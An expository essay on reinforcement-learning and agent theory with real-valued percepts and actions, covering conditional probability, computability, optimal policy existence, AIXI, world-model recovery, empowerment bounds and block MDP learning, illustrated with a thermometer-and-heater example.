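Suppose a window is open or closed with equal probability. A thermometer's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, centred on 17 if the window is open and on 20 if it is closed. The thermometer shows exactly 19. The usual formula for the probability that the window is open divides the probability of "open and exactly 19" by the probability of "exactly 19". A bell curve gives every single point probability zero, so the result is 0/0. An embedded agent gets the same ratio when it conditions on an action it is certain not to take. Everitt and colleagues could avoid this by requiring a positive probability for every action, but no distribution gives a positive probability to every number in an interval.

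The usual fix is to compare probability densities, here the probability per degree near the reading. At 19 degrees the density is 0.054 if the window is open and 0.242 if it is closed, so Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.054/(0.054 + 0.242) = 0.18 that the window is open. The ordinary formula gives almost the same answer for a reading between 18.95 and 19.05, and its answer approaches 0.18 as the interval shrinks.

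Some distributions have no density. If the thermometer may also be stuck at 20, one hypothesis puts all its probability on that reading. A reading of exactly 20 should convince the agent that the thermometer is stuck, because a working one shows exactly 20 with probability zero. Bayes' rule can handle this if one defines densities relative to a reference distribution shared by all the hypotheses, instead of per degree. With a finite or countable list of hypotheses, their weighted mixture can serve as the reference, so in principle an agent like AIXI could update on real-valued percepts.

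The theory defines the environment's predictions without the ratio, using a probability kernel that gives a distribution over the next percept for every history and action. An environment with finitely many percepts is already a rule of this kind. With real-valued readings, the kernel assigns probabilities to sets such as "between 18 and 19", and these probabilities must vary regularly enough with the history for the necessary integrals to exist. Kara and Yüksel's *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* uses two kernels, one for how a hidden state changes after an action and one for what the sensor shows in each state. By a theorem of Ionescu Tulcea, which replaces the product formula here, a policy and the kernels together determine a single probability distribution over infinite histories.

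The agent still has to infer hidden causes from readings, but here the answer is not quite unique. Changing the answer from 0.18 to 0.9 at a reading of exactly 19, and nowhere else, would not change the probability of any event. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, note that this is awkward for statisticians, who want an answer for the particular value they observed. If the answer must vary continuously with the reading, 0.18 is the only possible answer at 19.

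### A conditional probability that no program can compute

Even when the right answer is clear, a program may be unable to compute it. Ackerman and colleagues call a distribution computable if a program given random bits can sample from it to any accuracy. They prove that two quantities can have a computable joint distribution even though no program can compute the distribution of one given the other.

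Their simplest example mixes rational and irrational numbers. Suppose a program picks a reading between 0 and 1. If the window is open, it picks from a list of all the fractions in that interval. Otherwise it picks a point uniformly from the whole interval, which is irrational with probability 1. The exact reading then reveals whether the window is open. But a program that tries to work this out from the reading can use only finitely many digits before it answers, and any finite string of digits is the beginning of both rational and irrational numbers. No program can compute the conditional probability, because it jumps between 0 and 1 everywhere and computable functions are continuous.

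The difficulty remains even if the conditional probability is continuous. Ackerman and colleagues show this by encoding the halting times of all computer programs in the conditional distribution. A simplified example works on the same principle.

Suppose the thermometer shows a binary number with endlessly many digits. It begins with a random number of ones and then a zero, and $n$ ones stand for program $n$. The later digits are tosses of a fair coin, except that if program $n$ halts after exactly $k$ steps, the $k$-th of these digits is 1 if the window is open and 0 if it is closed. Samples are easy to draw, since the first million digits require at most a million steps of program $n$. If program $n$ halts, the exact reading determines whether the window is open, so the conditional probability that it is open is 0 or 1. If program $n$ runs forever, the reading contains no information about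 the window and the probability stays at 0.5. A program that could compute this probability to within 0.1 could therefore tell whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

Sensor noise removes the problem. Let $U$ be the exact temperature and let the thermometer show $y=U+E$, where the error $E$ is independent of everything else and has a bounded, computable density $p$. Then

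$$P(\text{open}\mid y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{\text{open}}\;p(y-U)\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y-U)\bigr]}$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{open}}$ is 1 if the window is open and 0 otherwise. With a bell curve for the noise, a late digit of $U$ hardly changes $p(y-U)$, so a program can estimate both averages from the early digits. If program $n$ halts after 1,000 steps, the state of the window changes the exact temperature by less than $2^{-1000}$. The noise hides so small a difference, and 0.5 is an excellent approximation whether or not program $n$ ever halts.

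A digital thermometer also avoids the problem, because its readings are discrete and, under similar assumptions, conditioning on a discrete variable is computable, though it may still be infeasible. Ackerman and colleagues mention functions that cryptographers believe are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Given the output of such a function, a program could find the possible inputs by trying them all, but this would take far too long.

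### When does a best power setting exist?

With infinitely many actions there may be no best one, as when action $n$ gives reward $1-1/n$. For discounted problems in which the agent observes the state, a standard theorem guarantees an optimal policy if the set of actions is compact, the reward is bounded, and both the reward and the distribution of the next state vary continuously with the state and the action. Continuity of the distribution means that the average of any bounded continuous function of the next state changes continuously. The heated room meets this condition if being half a degree warmer now makes it about half a degree warmer later, with some noise.

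The proof builds up the optimal value by repeated planning. Let $W_0=0$, and for a temperature $x$ and power $u$ define

$$W_{n+1}(x)=\max_{0\le u\le 1}\Bigl(r(x,u)+\gamma\int W_n(x')\,T(dx'\mid x,u)\Bigr)$$

where $T$ is the kernel for the next temperature. If $W_n$ is continuous, so is everything inside the large brackets. Since the interval from 0 to 1 is compact, some power attains the maximum, and the maximum also varies continuously with $x$. The next function $W_{n+1}$ is therefore continuous too. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $W_{66}$ is within 0.01 of the limit at every temperature. The limit is continuous and satisfies the same equation, so at each temperature the agent can choose a power that attains the maximum.

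Both conditions on the actions and rewards matter. If the power had to be strictly less than 1 and more power was always better, there would be no best setting. There is also no best setting if the reward equals the power, minus a penalty of 1 when the power is 0.5 or more. The agent can then earn 0.49 or 0.499, but a power of 0.5 earns −0.5. If the penalty applies only above 0.5, the best power is 0.5, even though the reward still jumps. Dorobantu, Azizzadenesheli and Yue (2022), in *Compactly Restrictable Metric Policy Optimization Problems*, allow harmless jumps like this one in their theorem for environments without chance. They also remark that finite sets of states and actions meet their conditions automatically. Every finite set is compact, and every function on it is continuous because no point has other points arbitrarily close to it.

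Many physical systems fail the conditions as first written down, for instance because a penalty grows without limit as the temperature moves away from its target. Dorobantu and colleagues suggest restricting the problem. If some continuous policy keeps the room between 10 and 30 degrees whenever it starts in that range, one can drop all other temperatures and every action that would lead to them. They argue that this suits real machines, because forces and voltages have limits and engineers usually understand a system well only near its normal operating conditions. The resulting policy is optimal only among policies that respect the restriction, so one that lets the room drop to 5 degrees for a while might be better.

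### Choosing an action for every reading at once

Choosing a best action after each reading does not guarantee a policy with a well-defined value. Suppose turning the heater off and running it at full power are equally good at every temperature. An agent could then choose full power on any set of readings and still make a best choice each time. But some sets of real numbers are too irregular to be assigned a probability consistently. If the agent used full power on exactly such a set, the probability that the heater is on at the next step would be undefined, and so would the policy's expected value.

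The agent can easily avoid this by always choosing off. In general, though, one has to show that the agent can pick a best action for every reading in a regular enough way, which is the problem of measurable selection. This is simple with finitely many actions, because the agent can put them in a fixed order and take the first that attains the maximum. Under the standard theorem's continuity and compactness conditions, a selection theorem shows that such a choice also exists for a continuum of actions.

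Without continuity, the selection may be impossible. David Blackwell gave a counterexample in 1965 using Borel sets, which are built from intervals or rectangles by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. The possible readings lie along the bottom of a square, and the possible powers lie up its side. There is a Borel set $B$ in this square whose projection onto the bottom edge is not a Borel set. The reward is 1 if the pair of reading and power lies in $B$, and 0 otherwise. For a reading in the projection, some power earns 1, so the best possible reward is 1. But any policy that one can describe with Borel sets earns 1 on a Borel set of readings. That set cannot be the whole projection, so the policy earns 0 after at least one reading where it could have earned 1. For any ε below 1, no such policy is ε-optimal after every reading.

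In a 1978 book, Dimitri Bertsekas and Steven Shreve repaired the theory by allowing more policies, which they defined using universally measurable sets. A set of readings is universally measurable if, for every probability distribution over readings, it differs from some Borel set only by readings with total probability zero. The shadow of a Borel set is always universally measurable, and some universally measurable policy picks a winning power for every reading in the shadow. Probabilities and averages are still well defined for such policies. For discounted problems with bounded rewards, Bertsekas and Shreve prove that ε-optimal policies always exist, and that an optimal policy exists if every state has an action that attains the maximum.

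A real heater would not use Blackwell's reward, and for any fixed distribution of readings, some Borel policy acts optimally with probability 1. His example matters more for proofs than for practice, because Majeed's remedy of replacing sums with integrals works only if the integrands are measurable, which has to be checked.

### A small action that reveals a hidden state

If the agent cannot see the whole state, compact actions and continuous rewards are not enough. Suppose a window is open or closed with equal probability, and the agent has two steps, with no discounting. At the first step it can test the window with a burst of power $u$, for a reward of $-u$. The thermometer then shows a rise of exactly $u$ if the window is closed and 0 if it is open. At the second step, power $v$ gives a reward of $v$ if the window is closed and $1-v$ if it is open.

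Without a test, the agent expects to earn 0.5. Any test with $u>0$ reveals the state of the window, so the agent can then earn 1, for a total of $1-u$. A burst of 0.01 gives 0.99 and a burst of 0.001 gives 0.999, but a burst of 0 gives only 0.5. No policy is optimal, even though the actions form a compact set and the rewards are continuous. The readings also change continuously with $u$ in the sense used so far, but the agent's beliefs jump from certainty to a 50 per cent chance at $u=0$.

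If the thermometer has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent's best guess is that the window is closed when the reading exceeds $u/2$. This guess is right with probability $\Phi(5u)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $z$. The total is $\Phi(5u)-u$, which reaches its maximum of about 0.645 at $u=0.235$. The agent therefore has an optimal policy, although it does worse than it could without the noise.

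Kara and Yüksel state general conditions for this. They replace the hidden state with the agent's belief about it, that is, a probability distribution over hidden states, which the agent does know. The standard theorem then applies to beliefs, provided that the distribution of the next belief changes continuously with the present belief and the action. They give two sets of conditions that ensure this, along with a compact action set and a bounded, continuous cost or reward:

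- The hidden state's transitions are continuous in the sense above, and the sensor's readings are continuous in a stronger sense called total variation. The probability of every event must change by a small amount at the same time.
- The hidden state's transitions are continuous in total variation, and the action has no direct effect on the sensor.

In the window example, the noise-free readings fail the stronger test. If the window is closed, the event "the thermometer shows exactly 0" has probability 0 for any nonzero $u$, however small, but probability 1 at $u=0$. With noise, a burst of 0.01 changes the probability of any event by at most 0.04. Kara and Yüksel's example of a sensor that passes adds noise with a continuous density to a continuous signal. The second set of conditions allows a perfect thermometer, as long as the action does not affect the sensor directly and the room's temperature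 is noisy enough.

These results are for discounted costs. Kara and Yüksel report that, under the same conditions, there is also a policy that minimizes the long-run average cost without discounting, but possibly only for some initial beliefs.

### Four kinds of theorem about agents

These tools can be used to check particular theorems. Two are about AIXI and its relatives. A third is from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that an agent's policy reveals its environment's transition probabilities if the agent is good at a wide range of goals. The others are about plasticity and empowerment, which Abel and colleagues define for a finite interface.

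| Result | Where finiteness enters | With infinite sets |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy exists for AIXI-style mixtures | the set of endless histories is compact | holds for real-valued percepts if actions are finite; can fail for a continuum of actions |
| A computable environment has a computable ε-optimal policy | a program lists all actions and percepts | can fail if "computable" means only that a program can draw samples |
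| A capable agent's policy determines a model of its environment | the environment has finitely many states | the error bound becomes empty for exact real-valued states |
| An agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment | definition of the interface | holds, because the definitions remain symmetric |
| Plasticity and empowerment have a bounded sum | entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of symbols | holds if either set is finite; otherwise the sum can be infinite |

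### AIXI with real numbers

Wyeth and Hutter derive the existence of AIXI's optimal policy from the fact that the set of infinite histories is compact when the alphabet is finite. The set is not compact when percepts are real-valued, but an agent with finitely many actions can still take the best one after each history, and measurable selection is simple. An optimal policy therefore exists as long as the mixture defines a probability kernel.

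With a continuum of actions, however, an optimal policy may not exist, as the window test without noise shows. "The window is open" and "the window is closed" are deterministic environments that a program can simulate, yet a Bayesian agent that gives each a weight of 0.5 has no optimal policy. This disproves the general claim that every mixture of such environments has an optimal policy. It does not settle whether AIXI would have one, because AIXI's mixture contains infinitely many other environments. Requiring each environment to respond continuously to the agent's actions would not help, because both window environments already do.

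The computability results use finiteness in another way. Some of AIXI's hypotheses may stop producing percepts, and Wyeth and Hutter study a cautious agent that then assumes the worst possible continuation. To approximate this agent's value from below, a program has to confirm statements such as "every continuation has a utility above 0.3". If the statement is true, the program can confirm the bound for each endless continuation after finitely many steps. By Kőnig's lemma, an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point has an endless path. So with finite alphabets, some fixed number of steps is enough for all continuations, and the program can finish checking. If the next percept can be any whole number, the program may have to check infinitely many branches after a single step.

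Leike and Hutter's theorem that a computable environment has a computable ε-optimal policy is harder to extend to real-valued readings for two further reasons. First, suppose the best policy switches the heater on below 18 degrees and off otherwise. A program that receives 18.000… digit by digit may wait forever for a digit that shows whether the reading is below 18. This matters little if the two actions are almost equally good near 18 degrees, because the program can read a few digits and, if the reading is close to 18, choose either action.

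The other obstacle is that conditional probabilities can be incomputable. Suppose the agent sees a reading from the thermometer that encodes halting times, and then earns a reward of 1 for correctly saying whether the window is open. If program $n$ halts after $k$ steps, an agent that has not read the $k$-th later digit can only guess. A policy that was nearly optimal after almost every reading would always have to read as far as this digit. If a program could compute such a policy, counting the digits it reads and running program $n$ for that many steps would reveal whether program $n$ ever halts. Therefore no program can compute such a policy, even though a program can easily simulate the environment. This problem does not arise with finitely many percepts, because a program that can calculate the probability of every history can also calculate the conditional probabilities by division.

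### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues assume an environment that is finite, stationary and communicating, with at least two actions. Stationary means the transition probabilities do not change over time, and communicating means the agent can get from every state to every other. The agent sees the state and acts deterministically. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either carry out a repair in several steps or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

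One can then estimate each transition probability $P$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent two incompatible sub-goals and observe which one it pursues. For instance, to find the chance that switching the heater on in a cold room makes it warm, one could ask for 100 attempts and let the agent choose between "at most $k$ successes" and "more than $k$ successes", with a different first action for each. If the true chance is 0.7, a good agent changes its choice when $k$ is near 70. With $P=0.7$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.07. If the agent is good only at goals that it must reach in its next step, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this for an agent that is optimal at such goals.

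The result assumes finiteness, and even its statement depends on that assumption. If the state is a real-valued temperature whose distribution has a density, the probability of moving to any exact temperature is zero. The formula then gives an error of zero, which is correct but uninformative, because guessing zero for every transition would be just as accurate. The agent also couldn't make 100 attempts from exactly the same temperature, because it would almost never return to it.

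The guarantee weakens well before the number of states becomes infinite. If one divides the temperatures into 1,000 bands and the next temperature is equally likely to be in each, every transition has a probability of 0.001. With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. To reduce it to a tenth of the probability, the agent would have to be good at goals with about 222,000 sub-goals. For small probabilities, the number of sub-goals needed for a given relative accuracy grows in proportion to $1/P$, and so with the number of equally likely bands. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions, and with fine enough bands every transition is rare.

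Bands would also require a new proof. Even if the temperature determines the chances of what happens next, the band usually does not, because a room at the top of a band behaves slightly differently from one at the bottom. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act at random or see only part of the state, as an agent that sees only the band does. But a model of how the bands change would still be less detailed than a model of how the temperature changes.

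### Infinite plasticity and empowerment

Abel and colleagues measure empowerment and plasticity in bits, as the information that flows from actions to observations and from observations to actions. They prove that over the same stretch of time, an agent cannot have the maximum of both. In a stretch of $k$ steps, the sum of the two is at most

$$k\,\log_2\min\{|\mathcal{A}|,|\mathcal{O}|\}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{O}|$ are the numbers of possible actions and observations. (Abel and colleagues' formula has $k-1$ in place of $k$, which seems to be a slip. It would make the sum zero for a single step, although an environment that copies a random choice of on or off gives the agent an empowerment of one bit.) The original heater, with two actions and two observations, therefore has at most 10 bits to divide between empowerment and plasticity in ten steps.

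The proof first shows that the sum equals the information that the actions and observations share, given what happened earlier. This cannot exceed the entropy, or average uncertainty, of either sequence. The entropy of one symbol is at most the logarithm of the number of possible symbols, so the bound requires only one of the two sets, actions or observations, to be finite. For a heater with an on-off switch and a real-valued thermometer, the sum is at most one bit per step, however precise the thermometer is.

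If the power setting can also take any value between 0 and 1, the bound disappears. When the environment reports the setting back without error, the agent can send infinitely many digits with each randomly chosen setting, so its empowerment is infinite. If the agent copies a random real-valued reading into its power setting, its plasticity is infinite. One of Abel and colleagues' lemmas also needs rewording. It tests for plasticity by whether the observations reduce the entropy of the actions, but a real-valued action can have infinite entropy whether or not the observations are known. The test can instead be whether the actions and observations carry any information about each other, which is still well defined.

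Noise limits the flow of information again. If the thermometer shows the power setting plus an independent error with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 0.1, no choice of settings can send more than

$$\tfrac12\log_2\Bigl(1+\frac{0.25}{0.01}\Bigr)\approx 2.35\text{ bits}$$

per step, where 0.25 is the largest possible variance of a number between 0 and 1. This limits the agent's empowerment but not its plasticity, because the agent could still copy the noisy reading exactly. To limit both, its power setting must have finite precision too, or be subject to noise of its own. A 12-bit converter for the power would be enough, and would limit the sum to 12 bits per step.

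## How can an agent learn when it never receives the same percept twice?

An agent with a real-valued thermometer almost never gets the same reading twice. In practice the same is true of a camera, because noise changes a few pixels between two photographs of the same room.

### Why counting fails

The simplest way to learn an environment is to count how often each outcome follows each situation. The heater has four situations, one for each combination of reading and action. If each occurs 100 times, the estimated probabilities are typically within about 0.05 of the true ones.

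Suppose the agent receives a photograph of the thermometer's dial instead of the word "warm" or "cold". After 400 steps, it has 400 records with one entry each. The next photograph matches none of them, so the agent has no data on what follows it, and more experience only adds more records of this kind. Leike notes that algorithms for MDPs typically need to visit every state several times, which is infeasible if a state is a screen with millions of pixels.

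Records of whole histories would not work even for the original heater. Hutter (2014) remarks in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that thinking in terms of histories discourages naive counting, because no history ever repeats.

### A bound that ignores the number of percepts

A Bayesian mixture can learn from photographs that never repeat. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible photograph, including ones the agent has never seen, so every new photograph shifts weight between the hypotheses.

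Suppose a mixture $\xi$ gives the true environment $\mu$ an initial weight $w$. The other hypotheses can only add to the mixture's probabilities, so for any actions and percepts

$$\xi(e_1\dots e_n\mid a_1\dots a_n)\;\ge\; w\,\mu(e_1\dots e_n\mid a_1\dots a_n)$$

The logarithm of $\mu/\xi$ is therefore at most $\ln(1/w)$. By the chain rule, this logarithm is a sum with one term per step. Averaging over percepts from the true environment gives

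$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\ln\frac{\mu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)}\Bigr]\;\le\;\ln\frac1w$$

The inner sum is the relative entropy, a measure of prediction error that is zero only if the two predictions agree. The bound holds for every $n$, and the number of possible percepts does not appear in it.

By Pinsker's inequality, if the mixture misjudges the probability of some event by $\delta$, the relative entropy is at least $2\delta^2$. With $w=1/1000$, the total error is at most 6.9, so the expected number of steps at which the mixture misjudges the probability of some event by 0.1 or more is at most 6.9/0.02 = 345. This bound is the same whether the percepts are two words or photographs.

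*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) quotes a version of this result that adds up the squared errors of the individual probabilities. That version is weak when there are many percepts. Suppose there are a million possible images, and the true environment chooses evenly among half of them while the mixture predicts an even choice among the other half. The mixture assigns probability zero to every image that can occur, so the relative entropy is infinite, but the squared errors add up to only 0.000004.

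Rich percepts can still loosen the bound by lowering the weight $w$. AIXI gives an environment with a description of $K$ bits a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so the bound is about $0.69K$. A description of 1,000 bits allows about 35,000 steps with an error of 0.1 or more. If the description also has to cover the shelves, labels and lighting of a warehouse and takes a million bits, the bound allows 35 million such steps. In the worst case, the environment has an unrelated rule for every image. Its description is then as long as the list of images, so the bound again grows with the number of percepts.

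The other drawback of a mixture is that it has to evaluate all its hypotheses on each percept, which no program can do for AIXI's mixture. A smaller set of hypotheses is easier to evaluate but may not contain the true environment. In that case, the theorem that Yang-Zhao and colleagues quote adds the relative entropy between the true environment and the best hypothesis to the bound. If this relative entropy grows by 0.01 per step, it reaches 10,000 after a million steps.

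### Predicting well without acting well

The bound covers only the actions the agent takes, so an agent can predict almost perfectly and still receive no reward. For example, a combination lock with two buttons might open only after the right sequence of 20 presses. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise, and no percept shows whether the presses so far are right. There are $2^{20}$ possible sequences, or about a million. If all are equally likely to be the right one, even an agent that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 attempts on average.

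A mixture that gives each possible lock the same weight has a total prediction error of at most $\ln 2^{20}\approx 13.9$. It predicts that almost every attempt will leave the lock shut, and it is almost always right.

The lock is also a small POMDP with 41 hidden states, which record the number of presses so far and whether they were all correct. So an environment with few hidden states can still be hard to learn. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) cites exponential bounds for learning finite POMDPs, and these bounds are essentially impossible to improve.

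Their own question is how often an agent must act badly if it knows only that its environment is one of $N$ arbitrary ones. Their algorithm, MERL, compares total rewards instead of counting transitions:

1. Among the environments still on the list, find two that disagree most about the value of some policy, considering only policies that are optimal in one of these environments.
2. If they disagree by more than ε/4, follow that policy for a fixed number of steps and compare the reward with both forecasts. With a discount of 0.9 and an ε of 1 per cent of the largest possible return, this takes 67 steps.
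3. Remove an environment once its forecasts have been wrong by more, in total, than chance would explain.
4. If no two environments disagree by that much, take the best action according to any one of them.

With high probability, the number of steps at which MERL's policy is not ε-optimal is at most of the order of

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here ε refers to the discounted sum of rewards itself, which can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. The number of percepts is again absent, but the bound grows with $N$, whereas the prediction bound for $N$ equally weighted environments grows only with $\ln N$. Lattimore and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in general. In their example there are $N$ actions, and each environment makes a different one slightly better than the rest, so the agent has to try them all.

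The constants in the theorem are so large that, for ten environments with the same discount and accuracy, it allows more than two trillion exploration phases. MERL's running time can also be exponential in the number of steps it looks ahead.

An infinite class of environments can still be learnable if it is compact. The distance between two environments is the largest difference, over all policies and histories, between a policy's value in one and its value in the other. If finitely many balls of radius ε cover the class, MERL can test balls instead of single environments, and $N$ becomes the number of balls. The class of all computable environments, which AIXI's mixture includes, is not compact, and no agent has a single finite bound that holds for every environment in it.

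Compactness alone may not give a useful bound, though. The heater's four unknown chances form a compact class, but a grid with 100 values for each chance has 100 million points. An agent that counted outcomes would estimate the four chances well in a few hundred steps. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. For MDPs, their bound is exponential in the number of states, while the true dependence is at most quadratic. Their bound is loose because MERL tests environments separately, even though one observed transition is evidence about many of them.

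### Percepts that reveal a latent state

The lock becomes easy if a display shows after each press whether the presses so far are correct. The agent then needs at most 21 attempts, because every wrong press reveals which button was right. The task is still feasible if the display shows a different photograph every time, as long as the agent can learn to read the photographs.

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) calls such an environment a block MDP. A block MDP has a finite set of latent states, and the current latent state and action determine the probabilities of the next latent state. Each latent state $s$ produces percepts from its own distribution $q(\cdot\mid s)$, and no percept can come from two latent states. So a function $\phi^*$, the decoder, maps each percept to the latent state that produced it. The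 agent sees neither the latent states nor the decoder.

The photographed dial is a block MDP with two latent states if every photograph clearly shows whether the room is warm. If some photographs are too dark to read, the problem is a POMDP. Du and colleagues admit that their assumption seems severe, but say that efficient learning requires it if rewards can depend on the latent state in any way, as they do in the lock.

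With a good decoder, which maps each percept to its latent state, the agent can go back to counting visits to states. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the problem then reduces to an MDP whose states are the few latent states. The hard part is learning the decoder from unlabeled photographs.

Du and colleagues' algorithm does this one step of the episode at a time. Once it can decode the photographs at one step and reach each latent state there, it does the following for the next step.

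1. **Regression.** It visits the known latent states, acts at random, and records each new photograph with the previous state and action. It then trains a function to guess the previous state and action from the new photograph. If all four combinations are equally common, the ideal guesses for the heater are:

| New photograph | warm, off | warm, on | cold, off | cold, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shows warm | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
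| shows cold | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

2. **Clustering.** All photographs of a warm dial get roughly the first row of numbers, however different their pixels are, and photographs of a cold dial get the second. The algorithm groups photographs with similar numbers and treats each group as a latent state.

3. **Planning.** It counts the transitions between groups and calculates, for each new group, the policy most likely to reach it. It uses these policies to collect data for the next step.

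This method cannot separate two latent states that have the same row of numbers, even if they lead to different futures. Du and colleagues therefore assume that the rows differ by at least a minimum amount. The method also needs more data if some latent state is hard to reach.

Without chance in the transitions, the required number of episodes is of the order of

$$M^2K^2H\,\ln|\mathcal{G}|$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $M$ is the largest number of latent states at any step, $K$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode, and $|\mathcal{G}|$ the number of functions that the regression can choose from. With three latent states, four actions, 20 steps and a million functions, this is about 40,000. There are about $10^{12}$ sequences of actions.

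Du and colleagues tested the algorithm on combination locks of this kind, with three latent states per step and four actions. The percepts were lists of numbers that contained the latent state along with random bits or noise. For comparison, they gave the latent states directly to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that here explored by occasionally acting at random. Q-learning could not solve locks of 15 or more steps within 100,000 episodes. They report that their algorithm, which saw only the noisy percepts, was exponentially better. However, the percepts were much simpler than photographs, since a linear function could decode some of them perfectly.

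Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics*, dispense with both of the extra assumptions. Their algorithm, MusIK, looks at a photograph and at another from several steps later, and predicts which action it took after the first one. Predicting an action from two consecutive photographs can merge latent states that behave differently, and the longer gap helps to tell them apart. To learn policies that reach every latent state about as well as possible, apart from states that no policy reaches with a probability of at least ε, MusIK needs at most about

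$$\frac{A^2S^{10}H^4\,\bigl(AS^3+\ln(|\Phi|H^2/\delta)\bigr)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions, $S$ the total number of latent states, $|\Phi|$ the number of candidate decoders and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. The set of percepts can be infinite. The tenth power is discouraging, since twice as many latent states make the bound more than a thousand times larger, but Mhammedi and colleagues consider this part of the bound loose. In a validation experiment, MusIK did as well as or better than other algorithms with guarantees.

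### What the decoder class hides

Both bounds assume that the designer's list of candidates contains a correct one. The number of percepts can still affect the guarantee through the length of this list, much as it does through description length in the Bayesian bound. If the list contains every way of sorting images into two groups, $\ln|\Phi|$ is 0.69 times the number of images. The guarantee is useful only if the designer knows enough to rule out nearly all of these groupings, for example by choosing a type of neural network that suits photographs.

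Recent lower bounds use environments in which percepts almost never repeat. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs block MDPs with only three latent states per step (good, bad and distractor) but $2^{H+2}$ percepts per step, about four million for an episode of 20 steps. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) uses four latent states per step and also lets the learner start from the middle of an episode. In the first half of the episode, such a restart puts the learner in the good state a quarter of the time. The learner still cannot tell which state it is in, because almost every percept is new and the logarithm of the number of possible decoders grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Sample-efficient learning is therefore impossible.

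An agent can also group percepts by the transitions before and after them, without a list of decoders. *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* (2022) studies how fast this grouping can work with data from a fixed policy. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the groups to learn to act. Pooling the data within a group makes the estimated values less noisy, but only if the groups are right. This approach seems better suited to a large set of recurring percepts than to a camera, because without a decoder that generalises, the agent cannot relate a new photograph to earlier ones.

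Even with enough data, finding the decoder may take too much computation. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes learning in block MDPs as typically intractable, because the problem inherits the hardness of supervised learning. Theorists therefore often assume a subroutine that solves a supervised learning problem, and ask what else is necessary. If the agent never sees the latent states, learning in a block MDP is strictly harder than the corresponding regression problem. If it sees them during training, as it can in a simulator, it can learn the decoder by regression from percepts to latent states. It then calculates the best policy for the latent states and applies it to the decoder's output. In Jiang's example, an expert with access to the simulator's state was a useless teacher. That cannot happen in a block MDP, because the percept already reveals the state.

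### Summarising a history by its future

If a single percept does not reveal the latent state, the agent has to summarise its history. Predictive state representations, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced in 2001, do this without hidden states. They use tests, which are questions such as "if I switch the heater on now, will the next reading be warm?" The summary lists the probability that each of a few chosen tests will succeed given the history. These probabilities must be enough to calculate the probability that any other test will succeed.

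Suppose a window stays open or closed throughout, and switching the heater on gives a warm reading with probability 0.7 if the window is closed and 0.2 if it is open. Let $p$ be the probability that the test "on, then warm" succeeds. If both positions of the window are equally likely, $p=0.45$. Two warm readings in a row have probability 0.49 with the window closed and 0.04 with it open, so in general their probability is $0.9p-0.14$. After one warm reading, the agent updates $p$ to

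$$\frac{0.9\times0.45-0.14}{0.45}\approx0.59$$

This one number replaces the belief about the window, and the agent can check it against its own future percepts. A POMDP with $k$ hidden states needs at most $k$ such tests if the probabilities of all other tests have to be linear functions of the probabilities of these $k$.

When the percepts are camera images, a test for one exact image is useless because the probability of receiving that image is practically zero. Tests must use features, such as whether the next photograph shows a warm dial, so the agent still needs a function that computes those features from photographs.

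### Grouping histories by their values

An agent that wants reward doesn't necessarily need to predict all its percepts. Hutter groups histories with similar action values. An action's value is the best the agent can expect after taking it, here without the division by the total weight. Suppose that for every action, these values differ by at most ε between any two histories in the same group. One can then build an MDP with the groups as states, giving each group a weighted average of the transitions of its histories. The best policy in this MDP loses at most

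$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in the original environment.

Histories in the same group may lead to quite different futures. In Hutter's example, one observation gives no reward now but always leads to a good group, while another gives some reward now but leads there only half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second observation's reward is 0.24 and both observations have a value of 4.74. By Hutter's theorem, the agent can treat them as one state, though the resulting process is not an MDP.

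The theorem also limits how many groups an agent needs. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, action values lie between 0 and 10. To keep the loss to at most 0.1, or 1 per cent of the largest possible value, ε has to be 0.0005. Dividing the range into intervals of this width gives 20,000 intervals per action. Two actions therefore need at most 400 million groups, however many percepts there are. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of actions, though Majeed reduces this growth by coding each action as a series of binary choices.

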